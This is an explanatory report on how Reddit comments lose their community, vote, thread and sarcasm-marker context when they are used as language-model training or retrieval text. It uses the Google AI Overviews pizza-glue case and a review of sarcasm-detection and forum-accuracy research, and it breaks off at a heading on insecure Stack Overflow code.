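# Losing Community Context and Irony Markers When Web Forums Become Training or Retrieval Text

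## What a forum post carries besides its words

Web forums are public sites where people post questions and comments and reply to one another, often under pseudonyms. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search answers, learn from large amounts of forum text, and some AI services also look up forum comments when a user asks a question. A person who opens a forum page sees each comment in context, including the community, the opening question, the votes, the surrounding replies, and sometimes a marker showing that the writer is joking. Software that collects the same page for a model often keeps the words and discards that context.

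The best-known case dates from May 2024, when Google had just introduced AI Overviews, machine-written summaries shown above the ordinary search results, to users in the United States. Someone searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza", and Landymore quotes the reply in *The Reason That Google’s AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza*. In a serious tone, it said that cheese can slide off for a number of reasons, then suggested mixing cheese into the sauce and adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue". Readers traced the advice to an 11-year-old comment on the forum site Reddit, and 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* was among the early reports. The evidence for this source is the similar wording, which Morris (2024) described as almost word for word the same in *Google’s AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza*.

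The full comment is in BGR's *Maybe Google Search AI is right* (2024). The commenter recommends an eighth of a cup of Elmer's glue, an American brand familiar from classrooms, promises extra tackiness, and says the glue will give the sauce "a little unique flavor". The commenter adds that any non-toxic glue will work. The AI answer, as Landymore quotes it, kept the quantity, the tackiness and the non-toxic glue. It omitted the school brand and the flavor, the details that do most to show the comment is a joke.

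Readers of the original page could judge the post by more than its wording. Landymore mentions the thread's title, "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily", the username fucksmith, the eight upvotes, and a competing answer that was the top comment, "Too much sauce, bro". Reddit would also have shown the name of the community, though Landymore does not give it. The quoted answer includes none of this and recommends glue in the same even tone as the sensible tip before it.

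Even so, a reader of the page can only infer that the comment is a joke, though the inference is very safe. The comment has no label marking it as a joke, and its eight upvotes may have come from people who laughed or from people who agreed. Its author did not respond to questions, according to The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*.

Google explained that month's failures in *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the end of May. It argued that overviews seldom invent things, because the system builds them from top web results, and that errors usually come from a misread query, a misread nuance of language, or a shortage of good pages on the subject. Its main example was a query about how many rocks a person should eat. Practically nobody had asked Google this before, hardly any serious pages dealt with it, and the overview drew on a satirical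 piece that a geological software company had republished on its website. The satire had thus lost its original setting before Google's system reached it. Google also acknowledged "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums" and named the pizza glue as an example of unhelpful forum advice.

The post announces more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and humor, and on user-generated content where it could mislead. It also reports content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries. That rate covers harmful or obscene overviews and does not measure how often an overview presented a joke as advice. The screenshots from that month are not a dependable record either. BGR reproduced one of a dangerous overview about depression, but Google says the depression overviews in circulation never appeared.

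Google does not say in the post which of the forum's signals its system had. Three months earlier, Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* had announced access to Reddit's Data API, which delivers posts as structured records, along with "enhanced signals" for understanding them. The announcement does not list those signals, though they could plausibly include scores and community names. Google also said it would keep using publicly crawlable pages as before, so the glue comment could have come through the API or from a crawled page. The Daily Dot asked how heavily Google weights Reddit comments and got no immediate answer. The system may never have had the comment's votes and community name, or it may have had them and given them too little weight, and these two problems would need different remedies.

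The advice was also hard to get rid of. Roytburg's *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (June 2024) relayed a finding by The Verge that a search on how much glue to add to pizza returned the same recommendation again, now citing a Business Insider article about the fiasco. The article had been written because the advice was absurd, but the overview repeated the advice without that context. When Fortune's reporters later tried similar searches, they got no overview.

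### The parts of a thread

Reddit consists of subreddits, communities that each have a name, topic, rules and moderators. A thread starts with a submission, such as a question, link, picture or story. Each comment replies to a parent, which is either the submission or another comment. The replies form a tree, and a comment's depth is the number of steps back to the submission. The parent often determines what a comment means. For example, "Works every time" is advice under a question about baking soda but a joke under a recipe with glue.

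Reddit users vote comments up or down, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. *What Is Reddit?*, an academic introduction to the site, explains that the comments with the highest scores appear first by default. Readers can instead sort by newest or by "controversial", which favors items with many votes of both kinds. The score alone doesn't show how divided the votes were, since a comment with 8 upvotes and no downvotes has the same score as one with 208 upvotes and 200 downvotes. Reddit has also deliberately blurred the separate counts to hinder voting bots.

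A comment's rank on the page depends on when it was posted and how the reader sorts, as well as on what voters thought of it. Sorting purely by score favors early comments, because more people see them and they have longer to collect votes. The "best" order uses a weighted formula to correct for this. The "hot" order favors newer items. The developers at mitodl, who maintain a copy of Reddit's code, describe it as logarithmic with an interval of 12.5 hours, which means an item needs about ten times the net votes of one posted 12.5 hours later to stay above it.

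The name of the subreddit is often the strongest clue to how a post is meant, since some are joke communities whose rules or customs call for false, absurd or satirical posts. But names can mislead outsiders and programs that read them literally. *What Is Reddit?* recounts that r/trees is about marijuana, and that people who wanted to discuss actual trees found the name taken and named their own subreddit after marijuana enthusiasts.

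Flair is a short tag that users or moderators can set on a post or a username. Stockton (2021), in *What Is Reddit Flair (and How to Use It)*, says that it adds "context or humor", and this mix makes it harder to use as evidence. In a support subreddit, flair may mark a post as a question, while elsewhere it may itself be a joke.

Moderators also remove posts. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, studied how Reddit users react to removals, and one participant regretted that nobody would now see the post or reply with help. Visitors to the page no longer see a removed post, but a copy of the page made before the removal still contains it, with no sign that the community's moderators later rejected it.

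The last item is the irony marker, an explicit sign that the writer does not mean a statement literally. On Reddit, the usual marker is "/s", for "sarcasm", at the end of a comment. It is the only one of these signals used solely to show what the writer meant. Writers omit it often enough that its absence is weak evidence that a comment is sincere.

### Why written irony needs help

When someone says "great weather" in a downpour, a listener can recognize the sarcasm from the tone of voice, the face and the rain, but a reader has only the words. Justin Kruger and colleagues' *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) reports five experiments which suggest that people overestimate how well they communicate over email. In one, participants sent sarcastic and serious statements to a partner by email or by voice and estimated how often the partner would recognize the tone. Senders expected a success rate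 of about 78 percent either way. The actual rate was nearly three quarters by voice but only 56 percent by email, where guessing would have given 50 percent.

Kruger and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of stepping outside one's own perspective. Someone who types a sarcastic sentence "hears" the sarcasm while typing and cannot easily imagine the sentence without it. This helps explain why writers omit irony markers where outsiders would most need them, since the joke already seems obvious to the writer. The partners in the experiment were people reading email, so the 56 percent does not estimate how well a language model would do. But the text they read was close to what remains of a forum comment once the community, the votes and the neighboring replies are gone.

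Forum users had learned the same thing from experience. In 2005, during a debate about creationism on a Christian forum, one user told another it was a good thing their post had a winking smiley, or people might think it serious. Nathan Poe replied that without a smiley or some other blatant display of humor, someone will mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing. Internet users named this Poe's law and soon extended it to extreme views of every kind. It is an adage, not a research finding. In 1983, Jerry Schwarz had already warned users of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, to avoid sarcasm or add a sideways smile. Some people take advantage of the ambiguity by posting an extreme statement with no marker and, if the criticism grows too heavy, replying that they meant it ironically.

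Strangers also lack the shared background that lets friends joke without irony markers. In the same period, AI Overviews recommended "squat plugs", which Lifehacker identified as an old joke on Reddit's exercise forums. Regulars there don't need a "/s" because they have seen the joke before. A newcomer could work it out from the replies or from how often the phrase appears, but someone who sees only that sentence in a search result has neither clue.

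### Two routes into a model

Forum text reaches a model's answers in two main ways. The first is pretraining, the earliest and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Each wrong guess slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. After many such adjustments, the model can write fluently and repeat much of what the text asserts, but it stores no orderly record of which page an assertion came from. If the pretraining text left out the community name and the score, nobody can look them up in the model afterwards.

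The second way is retrieval-augmented generation. The system finds the passages in a document collection that best match the user's question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them. Here the original page usually still exists when the user asks, so the system could in principle fetch the votes and the parent comment along with the passage.

Accounts of the glue case differ over whether training or retrieval caused it. Landymore treated it as a flaw of training on everything a company can scrape. Google says that overviews do not come simply from training data, because the model works with the search engine's ranking. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong*, Chirag Shah, a University of Washington professor who specializes in online search, thought it highly likely that the system used retrieval-augmented generation, though a Google spokesperson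 would not confirm it. Shah's view better fits the near-verbatim wording and the match between a search about cheese not sticking and a thread title about cheese sliding off. "Just because it's relevant doesn't mean it's right," Shah said, and the step that writes the answer does not check whether the retrieved text is right.

Training and retrieval both use a good deal of Reddit text. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2025) reports that Reddit's licensing agreement with Google is worth $60 million a year and that a similar one with OpenAI is worth an estimated $70 million. In announcing its deal, Google mentioned displaying Reddit content as well as training on it.

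Either route requires converting a page with boxes, indents, counters and tags into plain text. Flattening means doing this in a way that drops the community, votes, reply structure or irony markers. A pipeline may keep the order of replies but lose the scores, or keep single comments but lose everything around them. A filter that strips out stray symbols may delete "/s" as a side effect. Some of the lost information can be restored when the text is displayed. MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026) reports that since May 2026, Google's AI answers have shown a creator's name, handle or community beside some forum quotations.

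The same thing happens with ordinary web pages. When asked which presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Google's AI gave graduation dates for several, some of them long after their deaths. Morris traced the error to a university page that listed alumni who shared a president's name. The page explained this, but the AI's answer left out the explanation and presented the alumni's correct graduation dates as the presidents' own.

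### Sincere and accurate are different things

A comment's sincerity is separate from its truth. People who recommend a useless home remedy in good faith are sincere but wrong, and a joke can contain a true statement. Glue very probably would make pizza sauce tackier, as the Reddit comment says, but the comment is bad advice because people would eat the glue. Landymore judged "Too much sauce, bro" to be the real answer, even though it doesn't sound like an expert's.

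Signals on a forum page differ in how much they reveal about what the writer meant and whether the post is true. A "/s" is evidence of what the writer meant, but only hints that the literal sentence may be false. The rules of a joke community work in much the same way. A score is harder to interpret, because people vote for what is funny as well as what is correct, and a subreddit full of earnest enthusiasts can vote a shared mistake to the top. Among Google's repairs of May 2024, the limits on satire and humor deal with insincere text, while the limits on user-generated content that could mislead apply equally to sincere posts.

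## Telling whether a comment is sincere

Someone who suspects a forum comment is a joke can look for an irony marker, consider the community, read the surrounding comments, check the score, or see what else the author has written. Most evidence on how reliable these clues are comes from research on sarcasm detection, in which programs classify short texts as sarcastic or sincere. Kolchinski and Potts (2018), in *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection*, note that this literature generally treats irony and sarcasm as the same. Its results therefore cover comments whose writers don't literally mean what they say, whether or not they are mocking anyone.

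### What the "/s" marker catches

The largest collection of marked comments is the Self-Annotated Reddit Corpus (SARC), which Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017) present in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*. It holds 533 million Reddit comments from January 2009 to April 2017, of which 1.34 million carry a "/s". "Self-annotated" means that commenters labeled their own comments. Each comment comes with its author, subreddit, date, score and parent, which is nearly everything that flattening removes.

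The "/s" marker is noisy, so Khodak and colleagues filtered the data. They kept a comment only if its author had used "/s" in the same month or earlier, because people who don't know the convention leave all their sarcasm unmarked. They counted the marker only at the end of a comment, because elsewhere it may be part of a remark about the convention ("you forgot the /s") or of the HTML code for struck-through text. They also removed every comment below a sarcastic one in the reply tree.

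To see how many comments were still mislabeled, the researchers checked 500 comments marked "/s" and 500 unmarked ones by hand, with the full context in view. In 1 percent of the marked comments, the "/s" was part of the sentence and not an irony marker. Among the unmarked comments, 2 percent were clearly sarcastic.

Two percent is large compared with the share of comments that carry the marker. Of every 100,000 comments in SARC, about 250 have a "/s". If 2 percent of the other 99,750 are sarcastic, that makes 1,995 sarcastic comments without a marker, or about eight for every marked one. About 2.25 percent of all comments would then be sarcastic, and anyone who relied on the marker alone would find only 11 percent of the sarcastic ones.

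The ratio of eight to one is based on only ten comments, 2 percent of the 500 checked. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 percent to 3.6 percent, so the ratio could be anywhere from four to one to nearly fifteen to one. Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan (2018), in *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context*, report that the same check found about 3 percent, which would mean twelve to one, but the SARC paper gives 2.0. The true share on Reddit may be higher, because the check counted only sarcasm that was clear to the person checking. The filters had also removed replies to sarcastic comments and comments by people who never use the marker, and unmarked sarcasm should be common in both.

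The comments that do have a marker are an unusual sample. Writers tend to add one when they doubt that readers will get the joke, so Kolchinski and Potts describe the marked comments as sarcastic but not obviously so. Bamman and Smith (2015), in *Contextualized Sarcasm Detection on Twitter*, found the same habit on Twitter, where the hashtag #sarcasm serves the same purpose as "/s". People used it more when replying to someone who had never exchanged messages with them, who lived in a different time zone, or who was a celebrity with many followers, while close friends apparently did without it. Khodak and colleagues estimate that in July 2014 about 0.9 percent of Reddit authors marked sarcasm, against 0.002 percent of Twitter authors, and suggest that Reddit's anonymity explains the difference. A collection of "/s" comments is therefore most likely to miss the running jokes of a tight-knit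 subreddit, such as the "squat plugs" of Reddit's exercise forums.

### Community, score and place in the thread

How often people mark their sarcasm depends a good deal on where they post. Among subreddits with more than a million comments in SARC, Khodak and colleagues found less sarcasm in well-moderated and special-interest forums, such as those for science and the fantasy series *A Song of Ice and Fire*, than in controversial or loosely moderated ones. In *Was that Sarcasm?*, a survey of the field, Bagga, Bernard and colleagues (2024) call the men's rights subreddit the corpus's biggest source of sarcastic comments. They probably mean the highest rate rather than the largest number, since the chart in the SARC paper plots percentages.

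In the SARC subsets that Kolchinski and Potts used, 3.06 percent of comments in r/politics had the marker, against 0.53 percent in r/AskReddit, where users put questions to the whole site. Both rates are well above the 0.25 percent for the whole corpus, perhaps because of how the subsets were drawn, so the nearly sixfold difference between them is safer to use than either rate. Arguments seem to raise the rate further. Khodak and colleagues report that human annotators judged 12 percent of the examples in the Internet Argument Corpus, a collection of online debates, to be sarcastic. That is about five times the estimated 2.25 percent for Khodak and colleagues' own corpus.

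Khodak and colleagues considered giving their classifiers each comment's score and length, but left both out as "not particularly informative", based on early results and on how the values were distributed among sarcastic and other comments. This is consistent with people voting for jokes as well as for good answers. The finding applies only to the score by itself and to marked sarcasm, so it leaves open whether a high score means something different in a joke community than in a support forum.

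A comment's place in the thread matters because people often answer sarcasm with sarcasm. On Twitter, Bamman and Smith found that the words "sarcasm" and "sarcastic" in a message were among the best signs that the reply to it was also sarcastic. People replying to a sarcastic comment seldom mark their own sarcasm, because the tone is already set. Khodak and colleagues considered the labels in these chains so unreliable that they discarded every reply below a marked comment. A single "/s" at the top may be the only irony marker for a whole run of replies, and a pipeline that stores each reply separately separates them from it.

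### How well people judge strangers' sarcasm

Khodak and colleagues also built a test from SARC. Each item shows a thread and two replies to its last comment, only one of which was marked as sarcastic by its author. The marker is hidden, and the task is to pick the sarcastic reply, so guessing gives 50 percent. Five people each judged 100 items with the full thread in view. On items from all subreddits, they averaged 81.6 percent correct, and a majority vote among the five was correct 92 percent of the time. On items from r/politics alone, a subject all five knew, they averaged 83 percent and the majority vote reached 85 percent. The researchers attribute the larger gain from voting on the mixed items to the group's combined knowledge, since no one person knows every hobby and in-joke on Reddit but five people together know a fair number.

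Simple classifiers scored lower than the human judges but well above chance. One that counted only single words got 73.2 percent on the general test, and one that counted pairs of adjacent words got 75.8 percent. Words such as "obviously", "clearly" and "totally" pointed toward sarcasm, while "lol" and smiley faces pointed away from it. The classifiers saw only the two replies, so they trailed the judges partly because they lacked the thread and partly because the judges understood language better. Picking the sarcastic reply from a pair is also easier than judging a single comment, as a reader normally must, because the judge knows that exactly one of the two is sarcastic.

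In *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)* (Wallace, Choe and colleagues, 2014), three students labeled 3,020 comments from six subreddits on politics, religion and technology as ironic or not. They saw each comment by itself and could ask for the thread, the linked web page and the author's earlier comments. On average they asked for this context for 30 percent of the comments, though one student did so for only 12 percent and another for 56 percent. The odds of a request were about four and a half times as high for comments that at least one student ended up calling ironic as for the rest.

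The software required students to give a verdict before it showed them the context. Together, the three students reversed about half of their initial "ironic" verdicts after seeing the context, but only about 9 percent of their "not ironic" ones. In these doubtful cases, then, students without context more often saw irony they later rejected than missed irony they later recognized.

One of their examples shows why a single clue isn't enough to tell whether a comment is sincere. A comment in r/conservative began "Great idea on the talkathon Cruz", about the Republican senator Ted Cruz, and said that he had made the Republicans look like the sane ones. All three students asked for context. The subreddit's name suggested that the praise was real, but the commenter's earlier posts had repeatedly criticized Cruz, which suggested irony. All three students decided the comment was ironic.

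Wallace and colleagues then trained a word-counting classifier on the same comments. Its odds of error were about 2.6 times as high on comments for which the students had needed context, even after controlling for whether the comment was ironic.

### What context adds to automatic detection

Several groups then gave programs the context that people ask for, one kind at a time. The scores below are percentages. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the program labels correctly. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are sarcastic) and recall (the share of sarcastic texts that are flagged). In all four tests, about half the texts were sarcastic.

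| Study | Texts | Measure | Words alone | With parent | With author's history | With community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamman and Smith | Twitter replies | Accuracy | 75.4 | 77.3 | 84.9 | – |
| Hazarika, Cambria and colleagues (2018) | Reddit | Accuracy | 65 | – | 77 | 66 |
| Kolchinski and Potts | r/politics | F1, both classes | 74.3 | – | 77.6 | – |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Reddit | F1, sarcastic class | 74.6 | 76.7 | – | – |

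Adding the author's history improves accuracy the most, but part of that improvement in Bamman and Smith's study probably comes from how they built the dataset. Their sarcastic examples came from people who used the hashtag #sarcasm, and their sincere examples from people who had not used it during the period. A program could score well by recognizing the kind of person who uses the hashtag, regardless of what the tweet said. The results suggest that this happened to some extent, since the words an author typically used in *other* tweets gave 81.2 percent accuracy on their own, higher than all the features of the tweet itself combined.

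Hazarika and colleagues' system, CASCADE, used comments from SARC, where the same users write both sarcastic and sincere ones. It condensed each user's past comments into a numerical profile of writing style and personality traits, and built a profile of each subreddit from its text in much the same way. The user profile raised accuracy by about 12 points and the subreddit profile by about one. On political forums, adding the subreddit profile to the user profile helped more, raising accuracy from 70 to 74 percent.

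The one-point gain understates how useful a community's name is on the real site, where some subreddits are more sarcastic than others. SARC's balanced sample removes those differences. Kolchinski and Potts describe it as pairs of replies to the same parent, one sarcastic and one not. Both replies come from the same subreddit, so every subreddit in the sample is exactly half sarcastic, and a program cannot predict sarcasm from the subreddit's name alone. The gain therefore reflects only how much knowing the community helps a program interpret the words, which is a small amount.

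Kolchinski and Potts tried a much simpler author profile with only two numbers, counts of the author's past sarcastic and other comments. In a version of the r/politics data where only 3 percent of comments were sarcastic, adding these counts raised F1 from 58.7 to 64.7. In r/AskReddit, under the same conditions, the gain was less than a point. In one example, the program gave the non-sarcastic comment "lol woops!" a 78 percent chance of being sarcastic from the words alone, but 36 percent when the author's counts were included. This kind of profile is easy to compute, but it requires usernames and intact irony markers across many threads, and a flattened corpus may lack both.

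Including the parent comment improves sarcasm detection only modestly. In Ghosh and colleagues' Reddit test, it raised F1 by about two points for sarcastic comments and lowered it by about half a point for sincere ones. When they made sincere comments four times as common as sarcastic ones, the gain on sarcasm grew to nearly six points, mainly because the program found 35 percent of the sarcastic comments instead of 27.5 percent. On a set of debate posts, the reply that followed a comment helped about as much as the parent did. Replies evidently contain information about how other users took a comment, and a pipeline that keeps only the path from the opening post to that comment discards them.

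The way a program receives the context also affects how well it detects sarcasm. In the debate data, a neural network given the parent and the comment as one continuous text had an F1 score for sarcasm of 66.5, no better than the 67.1 of a network given only the comment. Two networks that processed the texts separately reached 72.2. Ghosh and colleagues argue that sarcasm often lies in a clash between a comment and its parent, and that merging the two too early makes the clash harder to detect.

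A public competition tested these ideas on a larger scale. *A Report on the 2020 Sarcasm Detection Shared Task* (Ghosh, Vajpayee and Muresan, 2020) compares systems that classified 1,800 new Reddit comments, half of them sarcastic. All the earlier turns of each conversation were available to the systems. The winner reached an F1 of 83.4 and the runner-up 75.0. One system that read only the comment scored 67.9, ahead of several that also read the thread, so having the context did not guarantee that a system could use it. The winning team found that going back more than three turns brought negligible gains. The organizers attributed the team's lead largely to extra training examples it had made from unlabeled conversations.

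### Why authors and readers give different labels

A "/s" shows that the author meant a comment sarcastically, whereas many other datasets use labels from outside readers, which record how a text came across. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) calls these intended and perceived sarcasm, and the two only partly overlap.

For the *iSarcasm* dataset, Oprea and Magdy (2020) asked Twitter users to send in one sarcastic and three sincere tweets of their own, explain why the sarcastic one was sarcastic, and rewrite it in plain terms. After quality checks, the dataset had 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere tweets. One sarcastic tweet thanked a writer for being "so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". Its author explained that the writer had berated them at a book signing and accused them of lying about a flight, which nobody could tell from the tweet alone.

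Three outside readers labeled each tweet, and their majority labels matched the writers' own with an F1 of only 61.6. Existing detection programs, which had scored as high as 87.4 on older collections, scored at most 36.4 on these tweets. Oprea and Magdy conclude that the older collections may contain mostly obvious sarcasm or have biases that the programs had learned to exploit.

They found a similar gap in an older Twitter collection, whose makers had removed the sarcasm hashtags and asked readers to label what was left. Of the 831 tweets that had carried a hashtag and were still online, readers judged 58 percent not to be sarcastic. Some of those hashtags may have named the tweet's topic rather than marked it as sarcastic, as in a complaint about sarcasm. Still, the result suggests that when a cleaning step deletes the marker and leaves the sentence, readers often take the sentence at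 face value.

The difference between writers' and readers' labels also affects programs. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network on Reddit comments that their writers had labeled, then tested it on debate posts that readers had labeled. Its F1 on sarcastic posts was more than ten points lower than that of a network trained on a tenth as many examples, all from the debate posts, and adding the parent comment no longer helped. Ghosh and colleagues mention different topics as another likely cause.

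The author's label is the better target for cleaning training data, because the aim is to find statements the writer never meant as true. Readers' labels are better for predicting which jokes will fool people. If every outside reader takes a deadpan joke seriously, readers' labels would mark it as sincere, even though this kind of joke does the most harm once a machine repeats it as advice.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

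All of these programs are older and much smaller than the language models now in general use, which people can ask about sarcasm without first training them to detect it. *RAM-SD* (2026) describes large language models as the state of the art in sarcasm detection, but notes that their answers depend on the wording of the prompt and that they struggle with cultural nuance. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, finds that size alone does not guarantee that a model understands sarcasm, particularly when the sarcasm depends on culture or context.

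Recent scores on dialogue are lower than those general verdicts might suggest. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 690 lines from television comedies, each with the preceding dialogue. The models had to classify each line as not sarcastic or as one of seven types of sarcasm. The most accurate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions to reason step by step, got 57.1 percent right. It recognized 33 percent of the deadpan lines, the type closest to a straight-faced forum joke, while a human annotator recognized 55 percent. Newer models have since replaced most of the five, so these figures are better evidence of which types are hard than of what current models can do.

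In the same experiment, the results depended heavily on the prompt. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified 91 percent of the lines that were not sarcastic. When Gao and colleagues told it to compare the emotion of the line with that of the situation, it recognized more of the deadpan lines, 50 percent, but it mistook 34 percent of the sincere lines for sarcasm, up from 9 percent.

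*SarcasmReasoner* (2026) tests models that take in sound and video as well as text. On MUStARD++, a set of sarcastic and sincere video clips, the best model without training on the task, Qwen3-Omni-30B Thinking, had an F1 of 63.1 averaged over the two classes. A support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, reached 70.1 after training on the task. A language model with 7 billion parameters beat both after it was trained on the task. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) also reports that such training improves models substantially. A forum pipeline that only prompts a general-purpose model to detect sarcasm may therefore be less accurate than one that first trains the model on the task.

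Television dialogue and video are not forum text, and the clips include tone of voice, which comments lack. Some tests on written text provide no context. *Small Wins Big* (2026), a study of sarcasm in mixed Hindi and English, uses prompts that contain only an instruction and the sentence. A forum operator would want to see a current model judge the same comments with and without the parent, the subreddit and the author's history. The comparisons of that kind described above date from 2015 to 2020, and the gains may be larger or smaller with current models. A newer model knows more about politics, hobbies and memes, so it might need the thread less often, but it might also make better use of the thread. Still, the students' reversals suggest that when the same words could be sincere or ironic, skill with language can't replace the information in the thread.

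### Why a good detector makes a poor filter

A detector that catches 85 percent of sarcastic comments (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 85 percent of sincere ones (its specificity) would roughly match the best system in the 2020 competition. If a company used it to remove sarcasm from 10,000 forum comments, at the 2.25 percent base rate estimated from SARC, 225 of the comments would be sarcastic and 9,775 sincere. The detector would flag 191 of the sarcastic comments and wrongly flag 15 percent of the sincere ones, or 1,466. Only 12 percent of the 1,657 flagged comments would be sarcastic.

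In general, with base rate *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*:

precision = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, because sincere comments are so numerous that even a low false-alarm rate flags many of them. For 90 percent of flagged comments to be sarcastic, the detector in the example would have to leave 99.8 percent of sincere comments unflagged, wrongly flagging no more than about one in 460. Even a detector that caught every sarcastic comment and left 91 percent of sincere ones unflagged, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with television dialogue, would have a precision of only about 20 percent.

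Published results show the same drop. The word-counting classifiers that Khodak and colleagues tested scored about 76 percent when choosing which of two political replies was sarcastic. When they had to find the sarcastic replies among all the replies in a thread, where fewer than a quarter were sarcastic, their F1 was at most 27, against 10 for random guessing. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the second task is clearly much harder. Ghosh and colleagues' network had a precision of 62 percent in a test where one comment in five was sarcastic. If only 2.25 percent of comments were sarcastic and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 13 percent.

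Whether such a filter is worth using depends on how much it matters to lose a sincere comment. In the example, the filter reduces sarcasm from 2.25 percent of all comments to 0.4 percent of those that remain, but it also discards 15 percent of the sincere comments. These would not be a random 15 percent. If the detector has learned that "obviously" and "totally" indicate sarcasm, it will discard comments from emphatic and exasperated people more often than others. A company with far more text than it needs might accept that, but a search system with only three comments on an obscure dishwasher problem could lose the one that answers the question.

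The picture changes when irony is common:

| Share of comments that are ironic | Ironic share of flagged comments | Ironic share of comments that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25% (estimate from SARC) | 12% | 0.4% |
| 12% (Internet Argument Corpus) | 44% | 2% |
| 50% | 85% | 15% |
| 90% (assumed for a joke community) | 98% | 61% |

In a joke community where 90 percent of posts are ironic, almost every post the detector flags as ironic is ironic. But out of 10,000 posts, it also passes 1,350 ironic ones and only 850 sincere ones, so a post that passes is still more likely than not to be a joke.

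A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that a comment is ironic by 85/15, or about 5.7. Learning that the comment comes from the joke community, rather than from an average spot on Reddit, multiplies them by about 390. That figure assumes that 90 percent of the community's comments are ironic, but even at 50 percent, the name would multiply the odds by more than 40. A pipeline that deletes the community's name and then runs a sarcasm detector to compensate is therefore replacing strong evidence with weak evidence.

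### Joke communities and satire

Counts of "/s" are a poor measure of how much sarcasm a joke community contains. In a forum that exists to parody scientific advice, everyone knows the posts are absurd, and a marker would spoil the joke. Such a forum could easily have a lower rate of marked sarcasm than r/politics, and a program that estimated base rates from the marker would rank it among the most sincere communities on the site. The hand check of SARC does not correct for this, because 500 comments drawn from the entire corpus give almost no information about any one community. The 90 percent in the table is therefore only an illustration. Measuring the actual rate would require reading a sample of the community's posts, preferably with help from a regular.

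The detector would probably perform worse there too. The table assumes that it catches 85 percent of ironic posts everywhere, but the marked comments used to train detectors are mostly short, exasperated replies. A parody of a helpful answer has the vocabulary, the patient tone and often the length of a real one. The deadpan lines in *Sarc7* and the examples in *iSarcasm* suggest that programs do worst on irony without verbal cues. Oprea and Magdy treat satire as a separate type of sarcasm, in which a text appears to support someone but is actually mocking them. Only 82 of their 777 sarcastic tweets are satire, too few to show much about how well programs recognize it.

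An alternative is to label the source instead of each post. Oprea and Magdy mention a 2014 Twitter collection that treated everything posted by two particular accounts as satire. They object that no account is ironic all the time. The objection also applies to forums, where even a joke community has sincere posts about its rules, its moderators or a member's bad news. If 90 percent of a community's posts were ironic, labeling the whole community as ironic would be wrong about one post in ten. That is a much lower error rate than the detector's flags have on ordinary Reddit comments, and it takes one decision per community instead of one per comment.

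Labeling joke communities doesn't help identify jokes posted in other communities. The pizza glue comment, for example, appeared in a thread with a sincere question and at least one sincere answer, so a filter that worked on whole communities would have had to either keep the joke or discard the good advice with it.

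## Telling whether a comment is accurate

Filtering every joke out of a forum would still leave sincere advice that is wrong. Few studies have asked experts to assess forum answers, and checking whether high-scoring answers are more often correct requires subject knowledge. It is therefore unclear how well the score, the obvious tool for finding wrong advice, works.

### Reddit answers graded by experts

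Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject. In one part of the study, the experts chose the better of two Reddit answers to the same question, one with many upvotes and one with fewer. The 65 pairs came from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, and r/AskHistorians. Averaged over the seven fields, the experts preferred the answer with more upvotes 62.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

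The rate was 80 percent in history and 77 percent in biology, but 50 percent in physics and 40 percent in technology. Each field had only five or ten pairs, so these differences may be chance. The overall figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, which puts its low end just above the 50 percent expected by chance. The experts also judged which answer was better overall, and a correct answer can lose to one that is more complete or easier to follow.

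In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), three dermatologists reviewed 300 Reddit posts in which people shared a photograph of their skin and asked what was wrong. On each post, they graded the highest-voted comment that offered a diagnosis. These comments averaged 3.28 out of 5 for accuracy, and 31 percent named a condition that none of the dermatologists had suggested. The dermatologists' judgments were an uncertain standard, because all three agreed on only 52 percent of the posts. They didn't grade lower-ranked comments, so the study can't show whether voters had picked the best diagnosis offered.

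Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*. They asked 17 people, eight of them doctors, to rate 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox on Reddit, the parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. Of 78 complete assessments, 63 fell into the top two of four quality bands and only three into the bottom one. However, the raters judged whole threads, and a thread can be good even if one reply is wrong, because other replies can correct the mistake. When a pipeline extracts a single reply, the thread's rating may not apply to it.

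On a scale where 5 is the least accurate, four doctors rated one of the Reddit threads, "Is this chickenpox? Help!!", at 5, 5, 4 and 3, while three people without medical training rated it 4, 3 and 3. This is only one thread, but it suggests that voters might overestimate the accuracy of health advice, since most of them are not doctors.

### Insecure code on Stack Overflow

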